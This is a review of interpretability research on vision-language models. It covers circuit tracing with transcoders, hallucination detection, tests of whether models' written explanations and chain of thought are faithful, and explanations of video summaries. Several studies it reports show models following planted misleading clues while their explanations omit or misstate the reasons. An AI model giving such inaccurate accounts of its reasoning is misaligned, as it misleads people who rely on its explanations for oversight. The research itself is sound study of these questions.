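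To find out when the model uses the information, Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object and adjacent tokens to the last token, where the model predicts its answer. On their 100 specific questions, blocking attention in the first ten layers had no effect, while blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of normal. Blocking it in every layer reduced performance only to 67%, so much of the information must have reached the answer through other tokens, possibly the words of the question. Qian and colleagues found that these indirect routes matter much less in captions.

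These experiments show where the information is and roughly when it moves. They don't show what the layers compute from it.

### A readable stand-in for each layer

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has thousands of neurons, transforms each token's vector separately. One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for "features" instead of studying single neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as whiskers.

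A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such features. It receives a vector x from the model and has to rebuild it from a few features out of a very large set. A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP and has to predict the MLP's output. For both,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

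Here z holds the strength, or activation, of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training brings ŷ close to x for a sparse autoencoder and to MLP(x) for a transcoder. A penalty or a fixed limit keeps most activations at zero.

Suppose a "whiskers" feature is active before an MLP and a "cat" feature is active after it. Sparse autoencoders could identify both features, but tracing the step from one to the other would still involve thousands of neurons. A transcoder replaces that step with a few active features, each of which reads from the input in one fixed direction and writes to the output in another.

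In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed a way to use transcoders to trace circuits, which are sets of connected features that together produce some behaviour. On text-only models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, their transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

### Building a graph of features

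Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied this method to a model that takes images. They replaced every MLP in the language model with its transcoder and built an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, and the candidate output tokens.

To calculate the edges, they freeze everything nonlinear at the values it had on that prompt, including the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the choice of which features are active. The rest of the computation is linear, so contributions simply add up. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

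$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

where a_s is the activation of the source. The virtual weight w measures how much the target's input changes per unit of that activation. It combines the direction d_s in which the source writes, the direction e_t from which the target reads, and a matrix J for the frozen computation between them.

Here is a made-up case for a feature that responds to cats:

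| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Fur | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Banana leaves | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total input to "cat" | | | 2.8 |

The error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that its transcoder does not reproduce, MLP(x) − ŷ. Adding it to the transcoder's output ŷ gives the MLP's exact output, but nobody knows what it represents.

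Unlike CAGE, this graph keeps evidence against a feature, such as the leaves here. But because the attention weights are frozen, as in layer-wise relevance propagation, it doesn't show why the model attended to the cat's patches.

### Circuits in Gemma 3

Yang and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model whose language model has 34 layers and receives 256 visual tokens per image. A transcoder has 163,840 features per layer, 64 for each of the vector's 2,560 dimensions, and uses only the 48 most active for any token. Training the transcoders on plain text, captioned pictures and questions about images took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors.

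To name each feature, Yang and colleagues collected the images and texts that activated it most strongly, and people looked for what these had in common. For visual features, they also used attention maps from the image encoder to see which part of an image might be responsible, although the maps sometimes missed the relevant region. People then merged similar features into single nodes and added up their edges to get a simpler circuit.

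Given a picture of a six-fingered hand and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered "5". The graph contained a direct path from the image through features that combined the look of a hand with the number five. Yang and colleagues found no feature for six or for six objects, and the model's raw score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. In a different task, they had found features that responded to groups of three objects, so the language model can represent at least some counts.

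This is evidence that the model went from "hand" to "five" without counting, which no heat map could have shown. It is less clear whether the image encoder failed to pass on the sixth finger or the language model ignored it. Yang and colleagues lean towards the encoder, but a missing feature is weak evidence for that, because the information could have been in an error node, in a feature pruned from the graph for being too weak, or in one whose meaning the annotators didn't recognise.

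Captions can need more than one graph. "Sea otter" is two tokens, so explaining it took one graph for "sea" and another for "otter" with "sea" already in place. The picture also activated features for sea lions, which look similar, for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins, and for the Pacific coast, where sea otters live. To identify the features more confidently, Yang and colleagues added 30 sea otter pictures to the 28,000 images they were searching. This helped, but a feature that responds to wet brown fur in general would now return many sea otters, and researchers could easily mistake it for a sea otter feature.

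### Changing the circuit

A label is more convincing if changing the feature has the expected effect. In steering, a researcher sets a feature's activation to a chosen value while the model runs. If d is the direction in which the feature writes, the vector h at that point becomes

$$h \leftarrow h + (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})\,d$$

Circuit patching changes a group of features together, using values from another circuit. Yang and colleagues traced the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars and again with a picture of Earth. In the Mars run, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on those for Earth. Later features and the final output then changed to Earth-related concepts, as they should if the feature labels are right.

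Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions in a version of the model with transcoders in place of MLPs. The results show what causes what in that version, but the original model could respond differently. Their conclusion that such experiments prove the circuits are causal is therefore too strong. They also judged the effects by inspection instead of measuring them, so it isn't clear how often an intervention works or how large its side effects are.

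### From circuits back to captions

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained their own transcoders for the same Gemma model, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. On average, the transcoders failed to reproduce 4.9% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs, versus 4.8% for comparable sparse autoencoders.

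For a noun or adjective in a caption, they scored every image patch by adding up its features' contributions across all layers. Each contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by how strongly the word's score responds to the direction in which the feature writes. They then removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured the change in the word's probability. In the published examples, patches chosen with transcoders were closer to the object, and lowered the probability more when removed, than patches chosen with sparse autoencoders. The paper reports no average over a larger set of captions.

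The advantage is also hard to attribute to the transcoders' features. If g is the gradient of the word's score with respect to an MLP's output, the contributions at one layer and position add up to

$$\sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot g) = \Bigl(\sum_i z_i\,d_i\Bigr) \cdot g = (\hat y - b_{\text{dec}}) \cdot g$$

Both methods were trained to make ŷ match the same MLP output, and both came within about 5%. Summing over all the features hides their individual contributions, so the two maps can differ only through reconstruction errors and the constant b_dec. The maps are therefore weak evidence about whether transcoders find better features. If transcoders have an advantage, it should appear in the paths between features, which the sum discards.

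### When the picture is irrelevant

For their false visual grounding test, Damianos and colleagues paired pictures with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" and "What is the capital of France?". A method that attributes answers to the image indiscriminately would do so here too. Removing the highest-scoring image patches barely changed the answer's probability, and the traced circuits had very few links from the image to the answer.

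The circuits are better evidence here than the removal test. The test would have given the same result for any ranking of the patches, even a random one, because the answer "50" doesn't depend on the picture. It confirms that the model ignored the image, but not that the method detected this. The patch maps still showed ten highest-scoring patches because any ranking has a top ten.

The test is also easy. Captions rarely contain words with no connection to the picture. A harder test would use words that fit the picture but are predictable without it, such as "tree" after "banana".

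### Predicting hallucinations from the shape of a circuit

Damianos and colleagues also asked whether circuits look different when a model hallucinates. They had Gemma answer 150 questions from HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark. GPT-5's annotations marked 100 answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. For each answer, they computed five measures of the circuit's shape without looking at what its features meant:

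| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes on a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Average number of layers a path spans | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Average distance between a path's first and last tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy (how widely activation is spread over features) | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of activation in the strongest feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

A simple classifier trained on these five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinations and its accuracy on correct answers, was 60%. If it were equally accurate on both, it would catch 60 of the 100 hallucinations and wrongly flag 20 of the 50 correct answers.

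With so few examples, the AUC is uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.59 to 0.77. There is probably some signal, but it could be very weak. Damianos and colleagues' random baseline scored 0.55 instead of the theoretical 0.50, which gives an idea of the noise.

It is also unclear what the signal reflects. The most influential measure was the distance between tokens, which grows with the length of the question and the answer. If correct answers were simply longer, the classifier could separate the groups without learning anything about hallucination. A comparison with text length alone would settle this. A comparison with the model's own probabilities, which take much less compute to obtain, would show whether the circuits add anything. Damianos and colleagues call the signal modest and don't claim to compete with existing detectors. The result justifies a larger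 study, but not the use of circuit shapes to check captions.

### What the graphs leave out

Both studies used Gemma 3 4B, a small model by current standards. Unusually, its visual tokens can receive information from later visual tokens as well as earlier ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that this complicates tracing, so other models may be easier or harder to trace.

Computing time is a serious obstacle to tracing long outputs. A graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, and collecting examples to interpret its roughly 1,000 features took another 20 processor-hours. The sentence "A cat is perched on a banana tree" has nine tokens, so it would need nine graphs. Tracing them would take three hours, and collecting examples would take up to 180 processor-hours, depending on how many features the graphs share. Labeling the features would take additional time. Each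 graph also treats the earlier words as fixed input. The graph for "tree" may lead back to "banana", and finding out why the model wrote "banana" requires another graph.

The features can be hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues often saw many near-duplicate visual features active at once. Damianos and colleagues found that only 4 of their 40,960 features were active for only one token each. A feature can respond to several tokens and still be interpretable, as a good cat feature should also respond to "kitten". But 45 features were active for every token they checked, and these can hardly represent any particular concept.

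Some researchers now doubt that a stand-in is necessary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons in language models add to the output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) goes further and argues, from work on image and language models, that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. Doing so would remove the error nodes and the need to train transcoders, but researchers would still have to show that it works where a model combines images and text.

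### How complete an account has to be

Even companies with far more resources have made complete explanations less of a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months, partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

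One alternative is to translate a model's internal vectors into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, and in tests on three Claude models they became more informative during training. But like a sparse autoencoder, a description covers the model's state at one point, not the steps between states. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are faithful.

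Many questions about a caption can be answered without a complete account of the computation. For the six-fingered hand, a researcher could train a probe to read the number of fingers from the visual tokens before they enter the language model. If the probe succeeds on new pictures of unusual hands, the encoder passed on the count and the language model failed to use it. If even a strong probe fails, the error more likely arose in the encoder.

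## Explanations that the model writes about itself

Asking a model why it wrote "five" takes seconds, while tracing a circuit for that word takes hours. The model's reply is a generative explanation in the sense that the model generates the explanation itself. The maps, scores and graphs described so far are generative explanations in a different sense, because they explain text that a model has generated. The output that the model explains may be a caption, an answer or just a choice between A and B.

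### Answers that come with reasons

When a model produces an answer together with a reason for it, researchers speak of self-rationalisation. Palaskar, Bhagia and colleagues (2022), in *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning*, trained several models to do this on three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | Where is the bus going? | Union Station | The sign gives that destination. |
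| E-SNLI-VE | Is a man playing the violin for a crowd? | Contradiction | He seems to be rehearsing alone. |
| VCR | What will happen next? | One person will praise the other's children. | She is looking at their photo and will want to be polite. |

Reasons in VQA-X mostly describe something visible, so writing them is similar to captioning. VCR uses scenes from films, and its reasons often depend on common sense about things the picture doesn't show.

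No type of model was best on all three datasets. Palaskar and colleagues also adapted T5, a text-only language model, to take image features. Features from CLIP gave it the most accurate answers on every dataset, but its explanations were no better than with features from an older object detector. Making T5 larger didn't reliably improve its explanations either. When it went from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, people's ratings of its explanations fell from 75.8 to 69.3 out of 100 on VQA-X and rose from 21.0 to 25.8 on VCR.

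The raters judged whether an explanation justified the answer, so the ratings measure plausibility. A control experiment suggests that they are weak evidence that the model used the picture. On VQA-X, a version of T5 that never received the image got only 43% of the answers right, against 75% with CLIP features, but its explanations scored 70.8, against 75.8 with the image. On E-SNLI-VE, the explanations scored 65.4 without the image and 65.2 with it. The comparison favors the model without the image, because people rated only explanations of correct answers, and the questions it got right were presumably the easier ones.

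### Before the answer or after it

Researchers call a reason written after the answer a post-hoc explanation, as opposed to a chain of thought, which comes first. With a for the answer, e for the explanation and r for the reasoning, the two orders divide the probability differently:

$$\text{answer first: } p(a \mid I, q)\; p(e \mid I, q, a) \qquad\qquad \text{reasoning first: } p(r \mid I, q)\; p(a \mid I, q, r)$$

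An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer, but it may still be accurate if the information that produced the answer also shaped the explanation. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the reasoning becomes part of the input. But the picture and the question are still in the input too, and the model may answer from those alone.

Whether a model reasons before or after it answers can affect its accuracy. Parcalabescu and Frank tested both orders on 100 VQA questions. When the models reasoned first, BakLLaVA's accuracy fell from 72% to 31% and mPLUG-Owl3's fell from 86% to 84%.

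### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank measure whether an answer and its explanation draw on the same parts of the input. Their measure, CC-SHAP, starts from the signed contributions that MM-SHAP also uses, averaged over the output tokens. It needs one list of contributions for the answer and another for the explanation, and takes the cosine similarity of the two:

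$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^{A}\, c_j^{E}}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^{A})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^{E})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the contributions have the same pattern, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are exact opposites. Here is a made-up case for a question about the colour of street paint:

| Part of the input | Contribution to the answer | Contribution to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
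| The word "colour" | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The painted line | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A parked car | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The products add up to 0.27, and the two lists have lengths of about 0.81 and 0.62, so the score is 0.27 / (0.81 × 0.62) ≈ 0.54.

The table gives the scores for post-hoc explanations and the text shares on VQA. The VALSE column averages over the benchmark's tests and the nouns from FOIL. For this column, the prompt contains both the caption and the foil.

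| Model | CC-SHAP, multiple choice (VALSE) | CC-SHAP, free answers (VQA) | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation after | Text share, reasoning before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | −0.04 | 0.22 | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | −0.06 | −0.07 | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | −0.05 | 0.12 | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

Three of the four models had positive scores on free answers, but only mPLUG-Owl3 did in multiple choice. The negative scores are so close to zero that they suggest the contributions are unrelated rather than opposite.

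Estimation error in the Shapley values could also explain some of the low scores, because independent errors in the two lists pull the cosine towards zero. If the errors were as large as the true contributions, even an answer and an explanation with identical contributions would score only about 0.5. Comparing two separate estimates of the contributions to the same answer would show how high a score is achievable.

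### Inconsistency or a different task?

Across all the datasets, the text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained than when they answered. Parcalabescu and Frank see this as a sign of inconsistency. They ask why a model that can answer without relying much on the image should rely on it more to explain a decision it has already made.

Much of the shift may reflect what an explanation contains. In one example, a photograph shows a man riding a horse through city traffic, and the question is "Where is the horse?". BakLLaVA answered "On sidewalk", and its explanation described the reins, several cars and the traffic lights. The question contains none of these words, so the model had to get them from the picture or make them up. The image's share rose from 10% for the answer to 36% for the explanation, as it probably would for any detailed description. CC-SHAP was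 0.47, so the answer and explanation still relied on considerably overlapping inputs.

Matching the number of image patches to the length of the text rules out one artefact, but Parcalabescu and Frank don't compare the explanations with ordinary descriptions of the same length. If the text share fell just as far when the model only described the street, we couldn't infer anything about consistency from the fall.

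A better sign of a false explanation would be a stated reason that had no effect on the answer. Suppose BakLLaVA had written that the horse was on the sidewalk because of the traffic lights. A researcher could hide the lights and check whether "sidewalk" became less likely. CC-SHAP can't test this because it doesn't take the explanation's meaning into account. It can also give a false explanation a high score. For example, a model might recognise a hand, answer "five fingers" because hands usually have five, and then write "I counted the fingers". The answer and the explanation may depend on the same image patches even though the model never counted.

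### Editing the question or the reasoning

Older tests change something in the text and check how the model's answer changes. Parcalabescu and Frank adapted six of them from research on text-only models and ran them on three models, all except mPLUG-Owl3. The ranges below give the percentage of examples that passed across the three models.

| Test | Change | An example passes if | Free answers (VQA) | Choosing a caption (COCO) |
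|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | Insert a word into the question | The answer stays the same or the explanation includes the word | 30–38 | 93–98 |
| Biasing phrase | Add "I think the answer is…" | The phrase doesn't change the answer unacknowledged | 0–11 | 62–64 |
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | The answer changes | 100 | 22–40 |
| Filler | Replace part of the reasoning with filler | The answer changes | 100 | 22–36 |
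| Added mistake | Put an error into the reasoning | The answer changes | 100 | 23–38 |
| Paraphrase | Reword the reasoning | The answer stays the same | 0 | 63–77 |

The scores of 100% and 0% on free answers both occur because the tests count new wording as a new answer, and almost any edit changes the wording. An example therefore passes every test that requires the answer to change and fails the one that requires it to stay the same.

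The horse example shows why this is hard to fix. When Parcalabescu and Frank inserted a phrase to make the question "Where is the trial-and-error horse?", BakLLaVA changed its answer from "On sidewalk" to "City intersection". Its explanation didn't include the inserted phrase, so the test marked it as unfaithful. But both answers fit the photograph, and the new one is arguably better. Someone has to decide whether the two mean the same, which depends on what they are used for. The difference would matter to a driver but hardly matters in a holiday caption.

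The tests seem to measure how easily any change to the model's reasoning changes its answer, not whether the answer depends on what the reasoning means. In Parcalabescu and Frank's results, cutting the reasoning short changed the choice of caption in 22%, 36% and 40% of examples for the three models. Paraphrasing, which should preserve the meaning, changed it about as often, in 23%, 36% and 37%. Parcalabescu and Frank still consider the tests meaningful in multiple choice, because a change of answer is easy to detect there.

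### Planting a clue in the picture

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) adds misleading clues to questions and checks whether models' explanations mention using them. It uses 100 questions about which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. The text clues are a written hint, asterisks around one option and the order of the options. The image clues are a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right positions.

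Each question came in two versions, one where the clue pointed to the right answer and one where it pointed to the wrong one. If the model was right in the first version and wrong in the second, the clue had probably changed its answer. GPT-4.1 then classified the written reasoning by whether it relied on the clue, dismissed it or left it out.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, acknowledged clues far more often than the other models, which effectively never did. But they acknowledged image clues less often than text clues, and when the clue was the thickness of a box or the position of an object, they almost never mentioned it. Some models reasoned towards the right answer, then switched to the wrong one without explanation. This could warn a reader that something else influenced the answer, but it happened less often with image clues, where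 readers most need a warning.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models cite a clue when using it seems reasonable. When models classified birds as water birds or land birds, they often cited the background. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, none cited gender, although it affected their answers. This difference fits the idea but doesn't test it. The evidence for closed models is also indirect, since OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning.

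Researchers disagree about how much an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that written reasoning compresses a large computation and must leave things out, so a missing clue may make it incomplete without making it false. In the paper's experiments with text-only tasks, many supposedly unfaithful explanations were rated faithful by other tests, including more than half of them for some models. Models also mentioned clues much more often when they had a larger budget for generating text, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not treating it as a sufficient explanation without further checks. The two positions are compatible. An omission doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning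 is false, but readers who need to know about the thick box still won't learn about it from the explanation.

### Admitting to a clue and following it anyway

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested whether models that acknowledge misleading clues are also better at resisting them. They used 50 pictures of coloured polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, described correctly without any clue. In one condition they marked a wrong answer in the image, and in another they added a written hint for the same answer.

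| Clues | Followed the clue | Followed it without mentioning any clue |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Mark and written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

With the hint added, the model acknowledged clues more often and made more mistakes. It still said little about the image in its explanations. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 came with an explanation that mentioned only the hint, and just eight came with one that mentioned the mark. A single score for "acknowledges the clue" would hide this difference. Asking the model to give its evidence and acknowledge any clues didn't reliably help. On 40 of the polygon pictures, this request eliminated mistakes in which the model didn't mention the clue, but the model still followed the clues 39 times.

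The pattern varied between models and tasks. In small tests with both clues, a recent OpenAI model listed as gpt-6-luna followed them in 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, without ever mentioning them in its explanations. With pictures of recoloured objects, it followed the clues in none of 48 cases.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested what it is in written reasoning that affects an answer. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with both misleading clues, placed different texts before its answer and had it complete the response:

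| Text placed before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's reasoning with the clues present | 3 |
| Its reasoning from the version without clues | 30 |
| Only its answer from the version without clues | 38 |
| Its reasoning without clues, with the answer removed | 1 |

Better reasoning seemed to correct 30 answers, but giving the model only the answer corrected more, and the reasoning barely helped once it no longer revealed the answer. The text therefore influenced the model mainly by stating a conclusion. Much of the edited reasoning was generic, and detailed observations might have worked better. Still, the result shows that a change in the answer after the reasoning is edited doesn't prove that the reasons mattered.

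### Removing an object the model may have used

Planted clues are artificial. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, instead removed an ordinary object, such as a backpack, with an image editor. After filtering out bad edits, they had 5,307 pairs of pictures from two datasets. For each pair, they measured how far the probabilities of the K possible answers shifted:

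$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl|\,p_k^{\text{original}} - p_k^{\text{edited}}\,\bigr|$$

If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. A language model checked whether the explanation for either picture mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift, so Menzat and colleagues calculated the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the object was mentioned.

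| Dataset | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (questions using world knowledge) | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| SNLI-VE (does the picture support a statement?) | 0.264 | 0.129 |

These are averages over eight open models. Explanations written after the answer scored higher than reasoning written before it, for every model on both datasets. That is surprising, since only reasoning written first can influence the answer. But all the correlations are modest, and models often left out objects that mattered or mentioned ones that didn't.

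Nearly every model scored about 0.9 or higher on a simpler pass-or-fail version of the test. An explanation fails only if the model's top answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the object. If the answer changes for 10% of pictures, even a model that never mentions any object scores 0.90.

Menzat and colleagues conclude that explanations written after the answer are more faithful, but noise may account for part of the gap. In a control with one model, they had the editor reproduce 500 pictures without removing anything. The average shift was 0.035 when the model answered first and 0.079 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.096 and 0.138 when the editor removed an object. So when the model reasoned first, more than half the shift occurred without any removal, perhaps because the model wrote new reasoning for each picture and small differences in that reasoning affected the answer.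 Such noise lowers the correlation even if the model mentions exactly the right objects.

Explanations written after the answer also have an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge. Once the answer is "hiking", any good explanation will mention the backpack, even one from a person who knows nothing about the model.

### True to the picture or true to the model

Some studies use "faithful" differently. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) call a reasoning step visually faithful if it describes the picture correctly. Suppose a model recognised a cat only from a food bowl but wrote that it saw the cat's body. By this standard, its reason is faithful if the body is visible in the picture.

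One method uses Claude Sonnet 4 to pick out the steps that describe the image and check each one. Its faithfulness ratings correlated with people's at 0.69. A second model then looked for false steps as they appeared, and the original model rewrote them. On MMVP, a test of visual detail, false steps by the 7-billion-parameter model ThinkLite-VL fell from 8.4% to 1.7% of all descriptive steps, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. When a different model looked for the false steps, they fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so more truthful reasoning didn't always lead to better answers.

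This kind of repair can even make an explanation less useful for understanding the model. If the model misread the picture and would have given the same answer anyway, rewriting the step removes the reader's best clue to the mistake.

Models can perceive an image correctly and still reason about it incorrectly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has models compare pairs of pictures with several differences. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% on detecting the differences but 58.3% on the faithfulness of its reasoning. In some failures, models ignored the relevant region and guessed, while in others they attended to that region but wrote something that contradicted what it showed.

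Newer systems can also produce pictures as part of their reasoning, for example by zooming in on a detail or drawing a line. *See2Think* (2026) records each of these steps and includes a test with wrongly rendered pictures to check whether the model uses the pictures it gets back. GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B generally chose sensible operations, but often had trouble carrying them out accurately or using the resulting pictures. So a zoomed-in view of the fingers in a model's reasoning doesn't prove that the model counted them.

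## Explaining video summaries

A video summary can be a shorter video made from selected clips, a text, or both. *VideoXum* (Lin, Hua and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 14,001 videos, treats these as three separate tasks. In the joint task, the clips and the text should match in meaning.

Only the written summary is generation in the full sense. A clip summariser gives every frame an importance score, and a fixed rule then keeps the highest-scoring frames, usually about 15% of the video. The training objectives in VideoXum show the difference. For clips, let p_i be the predicted importance of frame i out of T frames, and ŷ_i be 1 if people chose that frame and 0 if they didn't:

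$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clips}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[\hat y_i \log p_i + (1-\hat y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

For written summaries, the objective is the negative log probability of the text, summed word by word as for a caption. Each word depends on the words before it, whereas a frame's score in a clip summary doesn't depend on which other frames the system keeps. Explaining a clip summary is therefore much like explaining a regression. The outputs are numbers, and each frame still has a score however a researcher alters the video.

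A two-minute video sampled twice a second has 240 importance scores, so an explanation still needs a scalarizer to reduce them to a single number.

### Finding the fragments that matter

Apostolidis and colleagues set out the task of explaining clip summaries in 2022 and extended their work in 2023. Their explanations mark the parts of the video that most influenced the summariser's importance scores, and they compared several ways of deriving these marks from attention weights. Huang and colleagues (2023) instead drew causality graphs, which link the input, the scores, changes made to the input, and criteria such as representativeness and interestingness. In principle, such a graph can show why the summariser made a choice as well as which part of the video influenced it. But according to Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Multi-Granular Explanation of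 Video Summarization*, reading the graphs takes expertise, and Huang and colleagues didn't evaluate the explanations.

Tsigos and colleagues continued the work on marking influential parts. To explain CA-SUM, an attention-based summariser, they split each video into fragments, mostly at the cuts between shots, and compared two ways of ranking the fragments.

The first method uses CA-SUM's attention matrix, which holds a weight for every pair of frames. It averages the diagonal values, which are each frame's attention weight on itself, over each fragment. This needs no extra runs, but it works only for summarisers with an attention mechanism and requires access to their internals.

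The second adapts LIME, a surrogate method that works with any summariser:

1. Replace a random selection of fragments with black frames.
2. Run the summariser and average its importance scores over the whole video.
3. Repeat this 20,000 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the average from which fragments were visible, and use its weights as the fragments' scores.

For a video with ten fragments there are only 1,024 possible selections, so 20,000 trials leave little sampling error.

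### What happens when the top fragment goes black

To test the rankings, Tsigos and colleagues blacked out one fragment and compared the new importance scores with the original ones using Kendall's τ. If C pairs of frames keep their order and D pairs swap, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A value of 1 means the ranking of frames stayed the same, so a lower value means the fragment had more influence. The paper's description of the measure reverses this, but the arrows in its tables are right. A sanity violation occurs when blacking out the top-ranked fragment changes the frame ranking no more than blacking out the bottom-ranked one. The table gives results for the two standard datasets, TVSum (50 videos) and SumMe (25 videos), although some videos had too few ranked fragments to be included.

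| Dataset and method | τ without top fragment | τ without bottom fragment | Sanity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVSum, attention | 0.579 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| TVSum, LIME | 0.798 | 0.952 | 0.298 |
| SumMe, attention | 0.568 | 0.971 | 0.063 |
| SumMe, LIME | 0.747 | 0.886 | 0.438 |

On TVSum, blacking out attention's top fragment reversed the order of about 21% of frame pairs, compared with about 10% for LIME's top fragment. Attention was better mainly at picking the top fragment. In a smaller set of TVSum videos, blacking out only the second-ranked fragment left τ at 0.967 for attention and 0.909 for LIME, so LIME's second choice had the larger effect.

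Attention did surprisingly well, given how poorly it explains captions. But the comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage, because its scalarizer averages the frames' importance scores, while τ measures only their order. If blacking out a fragment lowered every frame's score by 0.2, LIME would give that fragment a large weight, yet τ would stay at 1. LIME would also give no weight to a fragment whose removal reordered the frames without changing their average score.

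The signs of LIME's weights may cause a second problem. A fragment that strongly lowers the average gets a large negative weight. If the method ranks by signed weight, as the paper's description suggests, that fragment comes last, where the test is meant to find fragments with almost no influence. This would explain why, on both datasets, LIME's bottom-ranked fragment mattered more than the two ranked just above it. Fitting LIME to τ itself and ranking by the size of the effect would be a fairer comparison.

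The evidence is also narrow. It all concerns one summariser, and some of it may come from as few as five videos, since the sanity violation scores for the SumMe videos with at least three ranked fragments at each end are all multiples of one fifth.

### From fragments to objects

A fragment can last many seconds and show many things, so Tsigos and colleagues also looked for the objects that mattered within it. A segmentation model outlines each object and tracks it across frames. The method then blacks out different combinations of objects throughout the fragment, repeating this 2,000 times, and fits a linear model to the fragment's average importance score.

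This worked much less well. On TVSum, blacking out the top object in the fragments that attention had ranked as most influential left τ at 0.954, against 0.989 for the bottom object. On SumMe, the top object mattered less on average (0.969) than the bottom one (0.949), and 69% of cases were sanity violations. Fragments chosen by LIME gave similar results. Objects in a single fragment may have little effect on the ranking of a whole video. Blacking out an object is also a rather crude way to remove it, since the outline that remains can still show what the object was.

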